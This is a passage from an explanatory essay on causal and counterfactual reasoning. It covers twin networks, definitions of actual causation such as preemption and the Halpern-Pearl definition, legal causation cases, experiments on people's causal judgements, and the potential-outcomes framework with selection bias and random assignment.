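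In the hospital's records, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. The drug looks this good only because most of the people who take it are resistant. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. So on average the drug does harm, and a randomised trial would show that. But this doesn't mean the doctors should stop prescribing it, because their current practice keeps about 44% of patients alive, more than if everyone or nobody took it.

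We can judge how well the doctors are choosing by asking what would have happened to untreated patients if they had taken the drug, using the same three steps as in the lawn example. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, only about 2% would have survived with it. A patient who died untreated was probably not resistant, so the drug would probably not have helped. Of the patients who went without it and survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it.

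### Two copies of the world

Updating the background can be laborious. At first, *weather* and *timer* are independent, so we can describe them with two probabilities. Once we know the ground is wet, they are no longer independent, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. In a model with hundreds of background variables, we might need an enormous table to record the dependencies that the evidence creates.

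Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, first presented in 1994, avoid this by drawing the model twice. In this "twin network", one copy represents what happened, the other represents what would have happened, and both share the same background variables. For the lawn, *weather* and *timer* feed into both copies, but in the hypothetical copy we replace rain's equation with "rain ← 0". We enter "the ground is wet" in the actual copy and ask for the probability of dry ground in the hypothetical one. Any program that can calculate ordinary probabilities on a network will return 0.31.

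The doubled network takes longer to compute. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) considers standard algorithms whose running time depends mainly on how densely connected the graph is. It proves that, with these algorithms, answering a counterfactual question takes at most roughly the square of the time needed for an ordinary prediction. So if prediction is feasible in a fully specified model, counterfactuals are too.

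A twin network's two copies aren't enough for questions that involve three or more hypothetical worlds, as *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) points out. The copies can also contain the same variable twice. Rain doesn't affect the sprinkler, so the sprinkler in the hypothetical copy is the same variable as the sprinkler in the actual one, although the graph shows two. Anyone who uses the graph to find which variables are independent may go wrong unless they merge such duplicates.

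Drawing both worlds in one graph also makes the do-notation easier to understand. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that the notation is a convenient shorthand, and that ordinary probability theory is enough if we write down a single model covering both the observed world and the altered one. They accept that we still need assumptions about how the two worlds relate, such as that aspirin works the same way whether people choose their own dose or someone else assigns it.

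### Where the equations come from

The arithmetic in these examples is simple, but the equations could be wrong. They are most reliable for things that people have built. Han and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that adds two binary digits and has given the wrong output for one pair of inputs. To find out whether it would have worked with a different pair, an engineer who knows the circuit's design and how its gates can fail can write down the equations and run the three steps. In physics and molecular biology, scientists often know the mechanisms well enough to do something similar. But Bareinboim and colleagues think that in many practical settings, particularly those involving people, there is essentially no hope of working out the full set of equations.

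Data can help rule out bad models. The lawn model implies that the sprinkler runs as often on rainy days as on others, which the gardener could check. Programs can also search data for causal structure, but they too need assumptions, for example that independences in the data would survive slight changes in conditions. Pearl holds that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone can't test.

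Suppose the gardener finds that the sprinkler never runs in the rain, so the timer evidently doesn't ignore the weather. Perhaps it has a sensor that keeps the sprinkler off while it's raining. Or perhaps the gardener's partner reads the forecast the night before and unplugs the timer if rain is predicted, and the forecast has always been right so far. Either way, the sprinkler runs on 28 of the 70 days without rain and the gardener's notes are the same, but the counterfactuals differ.

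| What controls the sprinkler | If we prevent rain, probability of dry ground | Given wet ground, probability that it would be dry had it not rained |
|---|---|---|
| A timer that ignores the weather | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| A timer with a rain sensor | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| A timer that someone unplugs if the forecast predicts rain | 0.72 | 0.52 |

If it hadn't rained, the sprinkler could still have come on in the arrangement with a sensor. In the arrangement with the forecast, the timer was already unplugged, so the ground would have been dry on all 30 rainy days. We can't distinguish these arrangements using any statistic from the notes, but we could by inspecting the sprinkler or running an experiment that prevented the rain.

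Sometimes even an experiment can't settle what would have happened. Under the moisture equation, a patch that is 3 points wetter than average after rain would also be 3 points wetter than average without it. But suppose the wetter patches are sandy hollows, which collect water when it rains and drain faster than the rest of the garden when it doesn't. A patch that is 3 above average after rain would then be 3 below average without it, and the answer to the gardener's question would be 7 instead of 13. If patches are as likely to be above average as below it by any given amount, the original equation and one that describes the hollows predict the same spread of readings with rain, and the same spread without it. Keeping the rain off a random half of the patches therefore couldn't show which equation is right.

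To tell the equations apart, the gardener would have to measure the same patch with and without rain, and assume that nothing else about it had changed between measurements. That assumption may be reasonable for soil, but it is much less so for a patient who has died. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), structural equations can make such assumptions hard to see, because the counterfactual knowledge in them is difficult to state plainly.

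Balke and Pearl give an example in which Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Neither is at tonight's party, and we want to know whether Bob would have come if Ann had. If he misses her parties only because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability that he would have come is about 90%. But suppose he misses them only when he is angry with Ann, and that when he is angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. An angry Bob would have come tonight, since Ann stayed away. He didn't come, so he isn't angry, and he would certainly have come if she had.

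The background variables therefore have to stand for something real, such as Bob's mood or the clay in the soil. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) accepts Pearl's method when the variables meet this condition, but not when chance remains after we have listed every real factor. If we add a background variable only to make the equations deterministic, the three steps will still produce a number, but it may not describe any fact about Bob.

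## When does the simple counterfactual test name the wrong cause?

Suppose the gardener's sprinkler has the rain sensor, which cancels a run if it rains. On about 12 of the 30 rainy days, the sprinkler would have wet the ground if it hadn't rained. The rain therefore fails the but-for test on those days, even though it was the only water that reached the lawn.

Philosophers call this preemption. One cause produces the effect and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. If the sprinkler has no sensor, it runs through the rain on those 12 days, and the rain and the sprinkler wet the lawn together, though either would have been enough alone. This is called overdetermination. Neither the rain nor the sprinkler passes the but-for test, which would lead to the absurd conclusion that nothing wetted the lawn.

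### Chains and influence

Lewis knew about preemption in 1973, so he counted an event as a cause if a chain of dependences connects it to the effect. Each link must pass the but-for test, but the first event can be a cause even if the effect would have occurred without it.

Suppose the sensor is on the roof and cancels the sprinkler's run at the first drop. The drops that have fallen past the roof but haven't yet reached the lawn would not be there if it had not rained. If they had vanished in mid-air, the lawn would have stayed dry, because the sensor had already cancelled the sprinkler. So a chain of dependence leads from the rain through the drops to the wet ground. This relies on Lewis's ban on backtracking. Otherwise, someone could argue that without the drops there would have been no rain, so the sprinkler would have run.

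Chains of counterfactual dependence don't help with overdetermination, because a running sprinkler wets the lawn whatever happens to the raindrops. Lewis thought nobody should use such cases to test a theory, because people have no clear judgements about them.

A story by the philosopher Ned Hall was harder to dismiss. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but no chain of dependence links the two, because if her rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would have broken the bottle anyway. Lewis called this late preemption, because Billy's rock remains a working backup until the bottle breaks. He used the term early preemption for cases like the rain sensor, which removes the backup before the drops land.

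The test would count Suzy's throw as a cause if the slightly later shattering that would have happened without it were a different event. Lewis rejected this solution because it creates too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of the death. In 1986 he cautiously proposed instead to compare Suzy's throw with an identical throw on a day when Billy is absent, when the shattering does depend on the throw. The process from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, so he counted her throw as a cause in both.

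In 2000 David Lewis proposed a new theory based on influence. One event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens, over a substantial range of fairly small changes. A cause is an event linked to its effect by a chain of influence. If Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, or thrown it sooner, the bottle would have shattered differently. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. In the lawn example, heavier rain would have left the grass wetter, with or without a sensor. If the sprinkler was also running, running it longer would have left the grass wetter too, so the theory counts both as causes in the overdetermined case.

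The theory also handles another kind of preemption. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance because they obey the senior officer. The sergeant's shout reaches them just as it would have if the major had been silent, so comparing it with a duplicate from that case wrongly counts it as a cause. But if the major had shouted a different order, the soldiers would have done something else, while changing the sergeant's order would have had no effect.

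However, influence is too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Jonathan Bennett in which rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affected when and how the forest burned, but few people would say it caused the fire. The poisoned man's dinner also counts as a cause again. Billy's throw has some influence too, since the bottle would have shattered earlier if he had thrown before Suzy. Lewis has to say that this change is too large to count, which requires a way to measure the size of changes.

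### Holding the backup fixed

Structural equations offer a different approach. The story of the bottle needs five of them:

- Suzy throws ← 1
- Billy throws ← 1
- Suzy's rock hits ← Suzy throws
- Billy's rock hits ← 1 if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, and 0 otherwise
- bottle shatters ← 1 if either rock hits, and 0 otherwise

If we replace the first equation with "Suzy throws ← 0" and recompute, Billy's rock hits and the bottle shatters, so Suzy's throw still fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw and also hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, the bottle survives. If we instead remove Billy's throw and hold "Suzy's rock hits" at its actual value of 1, the bottle still shatters.

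The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock turned this into a definition in 2001. A route is a series of arrows from one variable to another. It is active if the last variable depends on the first when we hold every variable on the other routes between them at its actual value. One event causes another if an active route connects them. Rain affects the lawn by two routes, wetting it directly and keeping the sprinkler off. If we hold the sprinkler off and remove the rain, the lawn is dry. The direct route is active, so the rain is a cause.

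In the overdetermined case no route is active, because the ground stays wet if we remove either the rain or the sprinkler and hold the other at its actual value. Hitchcock therefore also defined a "weakly active" route, which allows us to hold other variables at values they could have had but didn't. The rain then makes a difference if we suppose the sprinkler is off, and the sprinkler does if we suppose there is no rain.

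The strict version also misses some ordinary causes, as Halpern (2015) shows in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suppose one tap feeds two hoses, and either hose would wet the lawn. The lawn would have been dry if the tap had not been opened, so opening it is plainly a cause. But to check the route through one hose, we have to hold the other hose on, and then the lawn is wet whether or not the tap is open, so neither route counts as active.

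The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had published their own definition in 2001. They too allowed other variables to take values they didn't actually have, and added restrictions to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause. The restrictions were hard to get right. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead. Under the 2001 definition, A's loading the gun counted as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Halpern and Pearl tightened the definition in 2005 to exclude this, but other odd results remained. If 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another, only the 17 count as causes of the win. But if there is also a third candidate who receives no votes, the 2 count as causes as well.

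Halpern's 2015 version drops the hypothetical values. When we explain why we credit Suzy and not Billy, he observes, we point to what actually happened, which is that her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. So we may hold other variables only at their actual values. Given a model and particular values of the background variables, X = x is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X actually has the value x, and the outcome actually occurs.
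2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that if we set X to x′ and hold the variables in W at their actual values, the outcome does not occur.
3. No smaller part of X meets conditions 1 and 2.

X can be one variable or several. W can be empty, in which case condition 2 is just the but-for test, so everything that passes the but-for test is still a cause. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant events from being included in a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping a cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

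In the rain sensor example, let X be the rain and W the sprinkler, which is actually off (W = 0). Under do(rain = 0, sprinkler = 0) the ground is dry, so the rain is a cause. The umbrellas are not a cause, because the rain wets the ground without them whatever else we hold fixed.

If the sprinkler has no sensor and runs in the rain, removing the rain leaves the ground wet, whether or not we hold the sprinkler at its actual value of 1. Turning off only the sprinkler also leaves the ground wet, so neither is a cause on its own. But do(rain = 0, sprinkler = 0) gives dry ground, so the rain and the sprinkler are jointly the cause. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause", and thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

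The definitions disagree most about overdetermination:

| Is it a cause? | Rain, when the sensor cancels the sprinkler | Rain, when the sprinkler also runs | Suzy's throw | Billy's throw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | No |
| Lewis's chains (1973) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lewis's influence (2000) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
| Hitchcock's active routes (2001) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
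| Halpern and Pearl (2005) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halpern (2015) | Yes | Only jointly with the sprinkler | Yes | No |

Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one. At best, he hopes to show that his is useful, which requires testing it on more cases.

### The boulder, the antidote and the Queen

In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The hiker ducked because of the boulder, and he walked on because he ducked, since otherwise the boulder would have hit him. If causes of causes are always causes, as they are when we define causation by chains, then the boulder caused him to walk on. That sounds wrong, because a boulder rolling towards a hiker would normally stop him from walking on.

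Lewis accepted the conclusion that the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. He thought people who resist it confuse what boulders generally do with what this boulder did. Halpern's definition doesn't require the conclusion, because it doesn't use chains of dependence. If we remove the boulder, the hiker still walks on, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. So under this definition, the boulder is a cause of his ducking but not of his walking on.

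Poisoned coffee is a harder problem. An assassin means to poison someone's coffee but has a change of heart. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, puts an antidote in the coffee. The victim drinks it and survives. Most people would say that the antidote had nothing to do with it. But the equation for survival is:

survives ← 1 if there is antidote or there is no poison, and 0 otherwise

This is the equation for wet ground, with the antidote in place of the rain and the absence of poison in place of the sprinkler. Both conditions hold, as they do when the sprinkler runs in the rain, so any definition based only on the equations must treat the two cases alike. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the needless antidote caused the victim's survival. Under the 2015 definition, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, since the victim would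 have died if there had been poison and no antidote, but he concedes that intuitions may differ.

A variant of the story has the same structure as the rain sensor case. This time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already put the antidote in, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote leads to the poisoning and neutralises it, just as the rain cancels the sprinkler and replaces its water. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies. So by the reasoning that made the rain the cause of the wet ground, the antidote caused the victim to survive. But it seems strange to credit the bodyguard with removing a threat that wouldn't have existed without him.

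The opposite problem is that too many things can count as causes under the but-for test. Someone asks a gardener to water their flowers while they are on holiday. The gardener forgets, and the flowers die. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. Both omissions therefore pass the test, but people blame only the gardener.

### Normality or better models?

Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that judgements about causes depend partly on what is normal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, starts from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it and leave the routine things alone. Suppose someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00 arrives at 6:10 because of heavy traffic.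 Leaving at 5:20 would also have got them home on time, but people blame the traffic. Halpern proposes ranking possible situations by how normal they are and ignoring any that are less normal than what actually happened.

This works for the Queen, because a world where she waters a stranger's flowers is very abnormal, and one where the gardener waters them is more normal than what happened. It also works for the needless antidote. For the antidote to matter, we have to imagine that the assassin poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard did nothing, and Halpern argues that this scenario is not at least as normal as what actually happened.

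The variant is less straightforward. Halpern sets aside the world in which the assassin poisons the coffee without an antidote there, because it contradicts the story, in which the antidote prompts the poisoning. But to show that the rain wetted the lawn, we imagined a dry day on which the sprinkler was due to run but stayed off, which also contradicts the story. If contradicting the story makes a world abnormal, we lose the right answer about the rain. We could instead call a world normal if such things happen often. A dry lawn with the sprinkler off is common enough, since the gardener recorded 42 of them, but coffee with poison and no antidote isn't obviously rarer than coffee with both. We seem to need one meaning of "normal" for the coffee and another for the lawn.

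*Cause without Default* (Blanchard and Schaffer 2017) makes a more general objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it argues that it is hard to see how any single notion of normality could settle all the cases, and that the puzzles arise from badly chosen models. Some models include possibilities that nobody takes seriously, such as the Queen watering the flowers, while others leave out variables that matter.

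The needless antidote shows how a missing variable can mislead. An antidote can save someone only by neutralising poison, so we can add a variable for that:

- antidote neutralises poison ← 1 if there is antidote and there is poison, and 0 otherwise
- survives ← 1 if there is no poison or the antidote neutralises it, and 0 otherwise

There was no poison, so the actual value of the new variable is 0. If we hold it at 0 and suppose that the assassin had poisoned the coffee, the victim dies. On Halpern's definition, the absence of poison is now a cause by itself, so the pair is no longer minimal and the antidote isn't even part of a cause. We get the intuitive answer without mentioning what is normal. The extra variable plays the same role as "Billy's rock hits", without which we couldn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

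However, we could do the same to the lawn. If we add a variable for "the sprinkler wets an otherwise dry lawn", which is 0 on a rainy day, the rain alone becomes the cause. Halpern makes the same point about a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. He thinks this is an advantage, because the choice of variables shows what we care about. But then we need a reason to add the variable to one model and not to the other. The reason is that the sprinkler does put water on the lawn in the rain, while the antidote does nothing to unpoisoned coffee. That is a causal fact we have to know before we can choose the model, so someone who hopes to define causation without using causal notions can't appeal to it. Edgington's objection to Lewis therefore applies here too.

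Blanchard and Schaffer's reply is more convincing about the antidote than about the Queen. Saying that nobody takes the Queen's watering seriously is close to saying that it would be abnormal, so what is normal still affects the answer through the choice of variables. Adding a variable for neutralised poison also doesn't help when the assassin poisons the coffee because of the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, nothing neutralises the poison and the victim dies.

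Lewis thought, more simply, that the Queen's omission is a cause, as are countless others, and that calling it one sounds wrong only because it is almost never worth mentioning.

### How courts deal with two sufficient causes

Law students learn about two fires that merge and burn down a house, where either would have destroyed it alone. If the judge applied the but-for test strictly, each person who started a fire could escape liability because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. In the criminal law equivalent, one attacker stabs a victim at the same moment as another, acting independently, shoots them, and each wound is fatal on its own. Courts will generally hold the stabber liable for homicide, even though the victim would have died from the gunshot.

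The legal scholar Richard Wright built on an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré to develop the NESS test, which covers these cases. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Each fire belongs to a set of conditions that was sufficient to burn down the house but would not have been without that fire. The rain also counts as a cause, even when the sensor cancels the sprinkler, because the sprinkler never ran and so can't belong to any set of actual conditions that wetted the lawn.

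The NESS test resembles the regularity theory that Lewis rejected, and it has a similar weakness. In an example of Wright's, Paula poisons Victoria's tea. Victoria drinks it, but before the poison takes effect, Sharon shoots her dead. The shot killed her, but drinking a lethal dose also seems to be part of a set of conditions sufficient for death, so we need to explain why that set wasn't sufficient this time. Halpern objects that the NESS test doesn't clearly define "sufficient", and he uses structural equations to define it. On his 2015 definition of causation, the case works like Suzy's and Billy's rocks. If we hold fixed that the poison never took effect and remove the shot, Victoria lives.

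Many real cases involve amounts that add up. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, after which the fish die. His 2015 definition gives different answers depending on how much it takes to kill them:

| Amount that kills the fish | Cause of the deaths |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company, since the fish would have lived without either |
| 80 kg | Only the company that dumped 100 kg |
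| 50 kg | The two companies jointly, and neither alone |

Halpern notes that at 80 kilograms, the law would typically also treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause. He suggests handling this with a separate measure of blame, which takes into account what each company could have known about the other.

The US Supreme Court considered a contribution of this kind in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Joshua Banka died after a drug binge that included heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Banka had also taken oxycodone and two sedatives, and neither medical expert could say that he would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been "very less likely". Under federal law, a dealer faces at least 20 years in prison if a death "results from" the use of the drug. The trial judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause, and the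 jury convicted Burrage.

The Supreme Court reversed that conviction, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. It gave the example of a baseball team that wins 1–0 on a home run by its first batter. Anyone would say that the win resulted from the home run, but not if the team had won 5–2. The Court did not decide whether an exception applies when two causes are each sufficient, as with the stabbing and the shot, because no expert had testified that the heroin alone would have killed Banka.

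The government had argued that a drug should count if it contributes to a combined effect that is itself a but-for cause of death. A leading textbook on tort law had similarly proposed that when several people's conduct together is a but-for cause, but the test would clear each of them individually, each is a cause. This rule is close to what Halpern means by part of a cause, and it would cover the two polluters at 50 kilograms. But the Court noted that no judge had adopted the rule as of 1984. The Court also worried that a "contributing" cause has no clear lower limit, and asked whether making death 50% more likely would be enough, or 15%, or 5%.

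The decision is easier to defend as a reading of a criminal statute than as an account of causation. It also depended on a gap in the evidence. If the experts had known exactly how the drugs interacted, they could have said whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, and the ordinary test might have been enough.

### How people judge causes

Philosophers often test definitions of causation against their own intuitions, and experiments can show whether other people judge the same way. In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) showed people 18 short clips in which ball A collides with ball B, which then goes through a gate or misses it. They tracked the participants' eye movements and analysed data from 30 people in three groups of ten. One group rated how far they agreed that B would have gone through the gate if A had not been there. Another rated whether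 A caused B to go through or prevented it. The last group rated only where B ended up, for example whether it completely missed the gate.

The surer the first group was that the outcome would have been different without A, the more strongly the causal group agreed that A had caused or prevented it. Predictions based on the first group's answers correlated at 0.92 with the causal group's ratings. Whether B missed the gate narrowly or by a long way made no difference to the causal ratings.

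The eye movements suggest that people were imagining what would have happened. Before the collision, 23% of the causal group's rapid eye movements landed near the path that B would have taken without A, though nobody had asked them about that. The figure was 22% for the group that answered the counterfactual question and only 6% for the group that rated the outcome. Within the causal group, the model's predictions were more accurate for people who looked at that path more often.

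The groups were small. The researchers also counted eye movements made before the balls met, so people were, strictly speaking, imagining a future without the collision. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it still counts as counterfactual simulation.

Their results also raise a problem for the refined definitions. People were least inclined to say that A had caused B to go through the gate in clips where B was already heading for it, A knocked it off course, and B went through anyway. But A did to B's original path roughly what the rain does to the sprinkler. If we give the two paths separate variables and hold the original one blocked, A counts as a cause on Halpern's definition. People seem to have applied something closer to the plain but-for test. Football referees do the same with own goals, since a defender's deflection doesn't count as one if the shot was already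 on target.

Other research suggests that causal and counterfactual thinking can differ. Hoerl and colleagues describe work by David Mandel, in which adults read about a series of events that ended badly and then completed "if only" thoughts. They tended to mention things that would have prevented the outcome, rather than what people would normally call its causes. Someone soaked at a picnic may wish they had stayed indoors but still name the rain as the cause. Children also seem to understand causes long before they can reason fully about counterfactuals, as parts of that ability may not develop until the age of 10 or 12. If so, people don't need full counterfactual reasoning to recognise a cause, although they may still use it in difficult cases.

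People also seem to take norms into account when judging causes. Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, asked people about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and there are no pens left. People agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith had caused the problem than that the assistant had, although each had taken one pen.

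Halpern's appeal to normality would lead us to expect this, because only the professor broke a rule. But it doesn't follow that norms are part of what causation is. Knobe, in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, distinguishes two explanations. Moral judgements might be part of how people work out causes, or people might work out causes without them and something else might then interfere. Blanchard and Schaffer favour the second kind of explanation. On their view, it is easier to imagine the professor following the rule than the assistant leaving a permitted pen alone, so the professor's action comes to mind first. The wording may matter too, because saying that someone "caused the problem" can be a way of blaming them.

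## How do potential outcomes put the question to a whole population?

Philosophers and courts usually begin with an outcome and look for its cause, whereas a researcher testing a drug begins with the drug and asks how much difference it makes. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) thought that statisticians have more to contribute to the second kind of question, because they deal in measurement. Asking about effects also avoids some of the trouble with preemption. On a rainy day when the sprinkler would have wetted the ground anyway, the rain's effect on whether the ground is wet is zero, whether or not we call the rain the cause.

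### Potential yields

Jerzy Neyman introduced potential-outcome notation in a 1923 Polish paper on farming experiments, which appeared in English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He wanted to compare several crop varieties on one field, where some plots have better soil than others. He gave each plot a list of potential yields, one for each variety, showing what the plot would produce if the farmer sowed that variety there. The farmer sows only one variety per plot, so he learns only one yield from each list.

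To work out what a trial could show, Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot labelled with the yield that variety would give there. When someone draws a ball from one urn, the balls for the same plot disappear from all the others, because nobody can sow two varieties on the same plot. Neyman proved that if we draw several balls from each urn and average them, the expected difference between two averages equals the true difference between the varieties' average yields over the whole field.

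Drawing balls from urns amounts to allocating plots at random. Neyman didn't tell farmers to allocate plots that way, but Ronald Fisher did in 1925. According to Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, Neyman "objected strenuously" when someone credited him with having the idea before Fisher.

For the next half century, statisticians used potential outcomes almost only to analyse experiments. When they had only records of what people had done, they compared observed outcomes instead. The statistician Donald Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974) applied the same definition of an effect to both kinds of study. When Rubin visited Berkeley in the mid-1970s, he asked Neyman why nobody had done this before. Neyman, who didn't mention that he had invented the notation, replied that causal claims without randomisation were too speculative.

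### Defining an effect

A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient, a plot or a day. Y(1) is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over a population. Because the mean of a difference is the difference of the means, we can write it in two ways:

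E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the mean over the population. In the gardener's case, the units are days, the treatment is rain, and the outcome is 1 if the ground is wet and 0 if it is dry. Y(1) is always 1. If the sprinkler's timer ignores the weather, Y(0) is 1 on 40% of days, so the average effect of rain is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

An effect is always relative to some alternative. If someone says that a woman got a good job because she went to college, Imbens and Rubin ask what she would have done instead. She might have joined the army or an artists' colony, and the effect of college would depend on which.

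An effect is also not a change over time. Imbens and Rubin illustrate this with a puzzle by Frederic Lord, in which a university wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. The men's average weight is the same in June as in September, and so is the women's. One statistician concludes that there is no evidence that the food had any effect. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September, finds that the men gained more, and concludes that the food affects the sexes differently. Neither conclusion follows from the data, because every student ate the university's food and the records therefore contain no values of Y(0) to compare with Y(1).

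### The fundamental problem

We can't observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same unit, so we can't observe the effect on that unit. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grade pupil could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, we can see the pupil's test score under the programme they took, but not the score they would have had under the other.

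In his other example, we flick a light switch and the room lights up. This looks easier because we see the room both dark and light, but we see it dark before the flick and light after it. To treat the change as the effect of the switch, we have to assume that the room would have stayed dark if we had left the switch alone. Someone who had watched the light flicker on and off by itself wouldn't assume that.

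Holland calls this approach the scientific solution. It assumes that units are stable, or that different units are alike. A chemist might prepare two samples that seem identical in every relevant way, treat one, and use the other to show what the treated sample would have done without treatment. Careful work makes such assumptions plausible but can't prove them, and they are much less plausible for people than for lamps. Imbens and Rubin treat a person today and the same person last week as different units, because the headache may be worse today or the person may have become less sensitive to aspirin.

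The statistical solution is to estimate the average effect across a population instead of the effect on each individual. If some pupils take the new programme and others the standard one, we can use their scores to estimate the means of Y(1) and Y(0), and subtract. A state education director choosing one reading programme for every first grader needs this estimate, but it may be of little use to the parent of a child who differs from the average. The estimate is sound only if the pupils in each group are a fair guide to how all the pupils would have done on that group's programme, which depends on how they ended up in that group.

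### Six patients

Suppose a drug shortens an illness by exactly two days for everyone. Six patients have the illness, and a doctor gives the drug to the three sickest.

| Patient | Days ill without the drug, Y(0) | Days ill with the drug, Y(1) | Effect | Takes the drug? | Days ill observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 | Yes | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Yes | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | −2 | Yes | 6 |
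| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | No | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −2 | No | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | −2 | No | 3 |

A researcher sees only the last two columns. The treated patients are ill for 8 days on average and the untreated for 4, so the drug appears to add 4 days to the illness.

To see where the error comes from, we start with the observed difference:

E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated]

The bar means "among", so E[Y(1) | treated] is the mean of Y(1) among the treated patients. We now subtract E[Y(0) | treated], which is how long the treated patients would have been ill without the drug, and add it back again. This doesn't change the total, but it lets us group the terms into two differences:

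observed difference = (E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | treated]) + (E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated])

The first bracket is the effect on the treated, which here is 8 − 10 = −2. The second is selection bias, or how much the groups would have differed if nobody had taken the drug, which is 10 − 4 = 6. The observed difference is −2 + 6 = 4.

(Selection here means selection into treatment. In the earlier case where the gardener made notes only on wet days, the misleading association came from selecting which days to record.)

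Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove selection bias. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter on research design in economics, uses a 2005 US survey in which people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 people who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap is about 59 times its standard error, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain it. But people who go to hospital are usually less healthy already, and their stay may have left them healthier than they would otherwise have been.

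The decomposition also explains why the gardener's notes were so unhelpful. They give the same difference in how often the ground was wet, 0.6, for rain and for umbrellas. Here are three ways to arrive at that figure:

| Supposed cause | Observed difference | Effect on the days that had it | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Rain, if the timer ignores the weather | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
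| Rain, if someone unplugs the timer when the forecast predicts rain | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

In the last row, the observed difference understates the effect of the rain, because the sprinkler was unplugged on every rainy day.

The effect on the treated can also differ from the average effect on everyone. Imbens and Rubin describe four patients who would live for 7, 5, 5 and 7 years after surgery, or for 1, 6, 1 and 8 years on a drug. On average, surgery adds two years. A doctor who knows all this gives each patient the better option, so patients 1 and 3 have surgery and the others take the drug. The surgical patients then live for 6 years on average and the drug patients for 7, so surgery looks worse by a year. Yet surgery added an average of 5 years for the patients who had it. The selection bias is 1 − 7 = −6, because the surgical patients would have lived for only 1 year on the drug, while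 the patients who took it lived for 7 on average.

As with the imaginary drug for resistant patients, the doctor's choices still do better than giving everyone the same treatment, with an average of 6.5 years against 6 if everyone had surgery.

### What random assignment does

Suppose a lottery, rather than the doctor, decides which three of the six patients take the drug. Each patient is equally likely to be in either group, so over the 20 possible draws, Y(0) averages 7 days in both groups. The selection bias therefore averages zero, and the observed difference averages −2 days, which is the true effect.

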